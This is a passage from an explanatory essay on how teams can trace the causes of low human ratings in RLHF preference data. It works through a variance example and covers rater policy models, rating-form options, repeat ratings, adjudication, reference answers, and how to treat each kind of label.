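One objection to these results is that many comparisons involve a large gap in quality, so the cause of an occasional dissenting label hardly matters. The theory supports this if the same response is better under every reading of the prompt and every taste. For example, the answer "8" to the variance prompt is worse than C for everyone. Anyone who prefers "8" to some third response must also prefer C to it, so C always has the higher Borda count. Random flips at a constant rate below one half shrink the difference in Borda counts but don't reverse it.

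Many real pairs may be of this kind, since most of the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 pairs that Zhang and colleagues examined were not disputed, although some of the undisputed pairs were ties. Aouad and colleagues simulated personas with varied tastes, and standard training still agreed with the population's average preference 88 per cent of the time.

A second reply concerns the worst-case harm, which *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures as the best achievable average utility divided by the trained model's average utility. In the worst cases, this ratio grows exponentially as raters become more decisive. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues attribute the exponential growth to a mismatch between the responses that raters compare and those that the language model tends to write. They prove that when the two match, RLHF with a limit on extreme rewards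 comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. A team can therefore reduce the potential harm by collecting comparisons of its own model's current responses, even if it never learns why raters disagreed.

Neither reply covers mistakes that most raters share. If a confident false claim persuades most raters, the labels show a large gap in favour of the wrong response. The gap can also be large for some users and small in the opposite direction for everyone else, as with the Pell Grant.

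## How can a low rating be traced to its source in practice?

A team can start with the labels it already has. If a rater has judged many responses, their low ratings may follow a personal rule, such as marking down every conversation in which the user is rude. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses Annotator Policy Models to look for such rules. The method takes no extra rating time, but it only finds differences between raters. To find the cause of a single rating, the team has to collect more information.

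### Comparing raters' rules

Oesterling and colleagues designed the method for raters who label responses as safe or unsafe. It has three steps:

1. Describe each text by the concepts in it. GPT-4o listed safety-related words and phrases in BeaverTails, a dataset of chatbot responses with safety labels. After merging similar entries, the researchers had 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". An embedding model then marks about ten of them as present in each text.
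2. Fit a simple model to each rater's labels. One version adds up weights for the concepts present. The other learns rules such as "unsafe if concepts A and B both appear". Both treat a text as safe unless its concepts count against it.
3. Compare the models. They all use the same concepts, so a rule that appears for only one rater suggests a difference in judgement.

To test the method, five language models labelled BeaverTails responses about drugs and weapons. On responses held back from fitting, the weighted version matched 73 to 82 per cent of each LLM rater's labels and 90 per cent of the human labels that came with the dataset. But any two LLM raters agreed on 80 to 90 per cent of BeaverTails responses, so another rater's label usually predicted a rater's labels better than the fitted model did. The rule-based version caught only 47 to 78 per cent of the responses that LLM raters had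 marked unsafe. A rule can therefore be missing from the model fitted to a rater because the model fits poorly.

In another test, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one round of labelling and drugs as safe in another. The fitted models recovered both policies. This was an easy case because the planted difference was large and the concept list covered it well.

### What the rules revealed in DICES

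In DICES, 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations, in which users tried to provoke a chatbot. The raters had to judge only the chatbot's response, and safety experts supplied a reference label. Oesterling and colleagues added concepts for conduct, such as "model: asks a follow-up question", and compared each rater's rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels. They found three kinds of departure:

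- Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user had written, even if the response was safe.
- Some marked a response unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user.
- Some objected when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic.

The raters who judged the user's words had misunderstood the task, so their labels are rater errors. The other raters had filled gaps in the safety policy, which did not specify how to treat a change of subject or a follow-up question. The paper gives an example of each pattern but does not count the raters who fit it.

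This analysis defines departures by the experts' labels, which is a weakness. If the experts and the raters miss the same problem, the comparison won't reveal it. If a rater applies a stricter but sensible standard, the resulting rating looks like a departure. Oesterling and colleagues themselves think the objection to changing the subject has merit.

It is also hard to tell whether raters disagree because the policy is unclear or because their values differ. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied with kind remarks about nature and a question about Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. A clearer policy would make the labels more uniform, but the developers would have to choose between the two views to write it. Raters who then followed the new wording might still disagree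 with it.

Using the method on preference labels would require concepts such as "shows the working" and enough labels from each rater. MultiPref drew on 227 raters, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). That is an average of roughly 170 labels each, about half as many as in DICES. Even with enough data, a rule such as "marks down answers that use the population variance" would not show whether the rater misreads prompts, holds a false belief or prefers the other formula.

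### More options on the rating form

Extra options can record a cause that a forced choice hides. Suppose raters must answer yes or no to "Is 8/3 an acceptable answer?" If 40 per cent find only "yes" reasonable and 60 per cent find both answers reasonable, the share who answer "yes" could be anything from 40 to 100 per cent. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proves that forced choices cannot recover these shares, even if raters make no mistakes. It recommends adding "maybe" or letting raters select every reasonable answer. In the paper's simulations, one rating per item on such a form was as useful for choosing an LLM judge as three forced-choice ratings.

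"Both acceptable", "both bad" and "the prompt is unclear" should be separate options, because each needs a different fix. The team can also ask about the prompt before the rater sees any responses. The annotators for *PairPref* judged whether a request was answerable before they selected the acceptable replies, and their form listed "uncertain" separately from "none acceptable". At least one annotator rejected every reply in 46 of 400 situations, but both did so in only 20, so a single rater's "both bad" is often open to dispute.

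The meaning of "both bad" can also drift. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million blind Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of unchanged models. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent. Individual voters also became harsher, but the stronger model's share of decisive votes did not change in 2024. Subtracting the monthly change on other models' pairs removed most of the drift. A team can do something similar by having raters judge a few fixed pairs every month.

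Extra rating options help only if developers use the answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) let raters choose "neither response is valid", but removed every sample on which at least one rater had chosen it, which discarded some of the clearest evidence that the responses had failed. *ResponseRank* ignored ties, which made up 26 per cent of the MultiPref labels it used. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties are most common between closely matched models, so dropping them makes preferences look clearer than they are.

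### Reasons and repeated items

Asking raters a multiple-choice question about the reason for a label costs little. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) paid raters $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, or about 30 cents a pair. After each choice, raters said whether the response was more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful or better for another reason. The form also blurred the text except where the rater pointed the mouse. A record of the mouse's movements could show that a rater never reached the word "sample" in a prompt, which would suggest a slip. Raters returned to the prompt in only 26 per cent of trials.

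Written reasons are more informative than labels alone, because raters can give the same label for different reasons. One rater may mark down the answer 8/3 because "you should divide by 2", and another because "there is no working". A rater can also give different labels for the same reason. In an example from *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), an annotator gave two different labels, although both explanations depended on whether a scene was in Colorado. An annotator who does this may need clearer definitions of the labels.

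Checking written reasons takes a lot of work. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) describes VariErrNLI, for which four annotators judged about 500 pairs of sentences and explained every label. They then judged whether each explanation, including their own, supported its label. With 1,933 explanations, this second round required about 7,700 judgements. These judgements help separate errors from defensible differences, but people can defend choices they never made, as Wu's experiment with swapped responses showed.

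Having raters repeat a comparison tests whether their label is stable, without relying on their explanation of it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68 per cent of them. The figure was 59 per cent for the 29 comparisons in which they had first reported a slight preference, and about 74 per cent for the rest. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a team should repeat comparisons that drew a slight preference before looking for a deeper cause.

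### Second raters and adjudication

Using more raters per item reduces the effect of independent mistakes but takes more work. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online workers checked 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses for factual accuracy. Single ratings were correct 75.1 per cent of the time, while majority votes, which used an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, were correct 80.6 per cent of the time. At about 25 ratings an hour, a majority vote took about 13 minutes of work per sentence, compared with just over two minutes for a single rating.

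Showing raters evidence, in the form of search results and quotations, also raised the accuracy of single ratings from 69.3 to 73.3 per cent on the 280 sentences about which an AI fact-checker was least confident. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict did not reliably help, because raters tended to follow the fact-checker when it was wrong. A team that wants to know whether a rater will withdraw a label should therefore show the rater the definition of sample variance, not just say that the answer is 4. The benefit may not last, since evidence no longer improved accuracy once the raters had more practice.

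Adjudication, in which an expert or panel decides the label, costs more per item, so teams usually reserve it for disagreements. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data, supports this practice. An expert overturned none of 100 labels on which 21 LLM judges agreed, and 4 per cent of 300 on which they were split. But with 0 out of 100, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, and raters can agree on a false belief. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), ordinary annotators of medical text mostly agreed that there was no error, while medical experts and fact-checkers mostly found one. The experts saw a different selection of texts, which may explain part of the gap.

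Adjudicators should not see the earlier labels, and they should record their reasons. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), one team member rechecked disputed labels without seeing the originals or the verdicts of two LLM judges. Both judges had contradicted 26 of the rechecked labels from HaluEval, a dataset for detecting made-up answers, and the evidence did not support 24 of those labels. By contrast, the three readers in *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) saw one another's first labels when they discussed 152 disputed texts. They reached a unanimous decision every time and did not always follow the majority, but they recorded no reasons, so nobody can tell whether argument or deference settled a case.

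### Checking against a reference answer

A reference answer is easy to reuse, but it has to cover every acceptable answer. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that LLM judges with only a reference give low scores to correct answers that the reference omits. A reference for the bare variance prompt must therefore include both 4 and 8/3.

How much a reference helps also depends on the task. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that a reference helped LLM judges with single-answer questions. For news summaries, where many versions are acceptable, adding a correct reference summary removed 82 per cent of the precision that judges had gained from seeing the article. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), LLM judges often failed to follow a reference that conflicted with what they had learned in training.

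Reference items, which have known answers, can also help find unreliable raters. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) mixed them in at a rate of 2 per cent, paused and retrained raters who fell below its standard, and reviewed the affected batches. At that rate, someone who labels 350 items sees only seven reference items. A rater who gets a fifth of items wrong would still get all seven right about 21 per cent of the time.

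### An order for the checks

The order matters because a rater who has seen an explanation can no longer give a fresh label. The table traces a low rating for "8/3" as an answer to "Compute the variance of 2, 4, 6".

| Check | Possible result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The team compares the response with a reference that covers both conventions | 8/3 is the correct population variance | Response failure, unless the surrounding text has a fault |
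| The same rater scores it again days later, without seeing the first score | Low again | Most slips and non-attitudes |
| The rater scores it for "population variance" and for "sample variance", mixed in with other items | High for population, low for sample | A false belief about the population formula and a general dislike of the response; the missing word explains the rating |
| | Low for both | The missing word as the only cause |
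| If both scores are low, the rater sees the definitions and says whether the scores stand | Withdraws the low score for "population variance" | Taste as the main cause, unless the rater is only being polite |
| | Keeps it and asks for the working | A false belief as the main cause |
| An expert reviews what remains, with "undetermined" as an allowed verdict | No cause fits the record better than another | Nothing further |

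A rater's written reasons and the options they ticked on the form can shorten this process. For example, a rater who ticked "the prompt is unclear" can go straight to the two completed prompts.

Other low ratings can be traced without every check in the table. If the response is "8", comparing it with the reference is enough to show that the response is wrong. If the prompt says "sample variance" and the response is 4, the same comparison rules out a wrong answer, and the completed prompts are unnecessary. A second rating and the definition can then help show whether the rater made a slip, held a false belief or preferred shorter answers.

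The procedure often has to stop before the team finds a cause. If a thumbs-down on the answer 8/3 is anonymous, the team can only compare the answer with the reference, so the prompt, a mistake and taste all remain possible causes. New raters could show how often people want the sample variance, but not what this user wanted. If a hired rater gives a low score one day and a high one the next, the team can't tell whether the rater made a slip or has no preference. A rater may also have had two reasons at once, such as expecting 4 and disliking the layout. In these cases, the correct verdict is "undetermined" rather than the most common cause in the dataset.

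This has a precedent in medicine. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), annotators could decline to answer a question about a patient. The study excluded the question if both annotators declined, or if the senior specialist who reviewed their disagreements declined.

At 30 cents a rating, one repeat rating and ratings for two completed prompts cost 90 cents per item, not counting any expert's time. The total is $9,000 for 10,000 items, or $450 for a sample of 500. A random sample is better for estimating how common each cause is, because a search limited to disputed items misses the mistakes that raters share.

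### What to do with the label

| Finding | Treatment | Variance example |
|---|---|---|
| Response failure | Keep | The low rating for "8" stays as it is |
| Slip or false belief | Correct | The rater raises the score for 4 after noticing "sample" |
| Underspecified prompt, rater's reading known | Attach the context | The low rating for 8/3 goes with "Compute the sample variance of 2, 4, 6" |
| Taste difference | Keep the full distribution | Seven raters prefer the bare number and three the derivation |
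| No preference | Record a tie, or discard | Two responses both give 4 in nearly the same words |
| Undetermined | Discard from training, but keep the record | An anonymous thumbs-down on 8/3 |

A correction should come from the rater or a reference that settles the question, not from a majority vote. If a false belief caused the low rating, the team also needs to recheck the rater's other labels on the same subject. The team should keep the original label in case the correction is wrong.

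Context belongs with a label only if the rater had that reading in mind, and the reward model must receive it too.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that when raters differ in taste, developers should release each rater's preferences instead of an average. A reward model that predicts a range of scores can then learn from the disagreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* instead kept the three labels that agreed most and dropped samples on which even those three were far apart. It attributed such wide disagreement to tasks that were too subjective or to raters who had missed something, but those two problems need different treatment.

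Items should be discarded only as a last resort. When two stages of labelling in *SafeTutors* (2026) gave inconsistent results for 57 of 1,500 items, the reviewer removed the 21 with faulty questions and kept the other 36, flagging them as valid but ambiguous. A preference team can likewise keep and flag unclear prompts. The variance prompt that doesn't specify sample or population variance is not useful for teaching a reward model that 4 is a better answer than 8/3, but it is a good test of whether a language model asks which variance the user wants or gives both.
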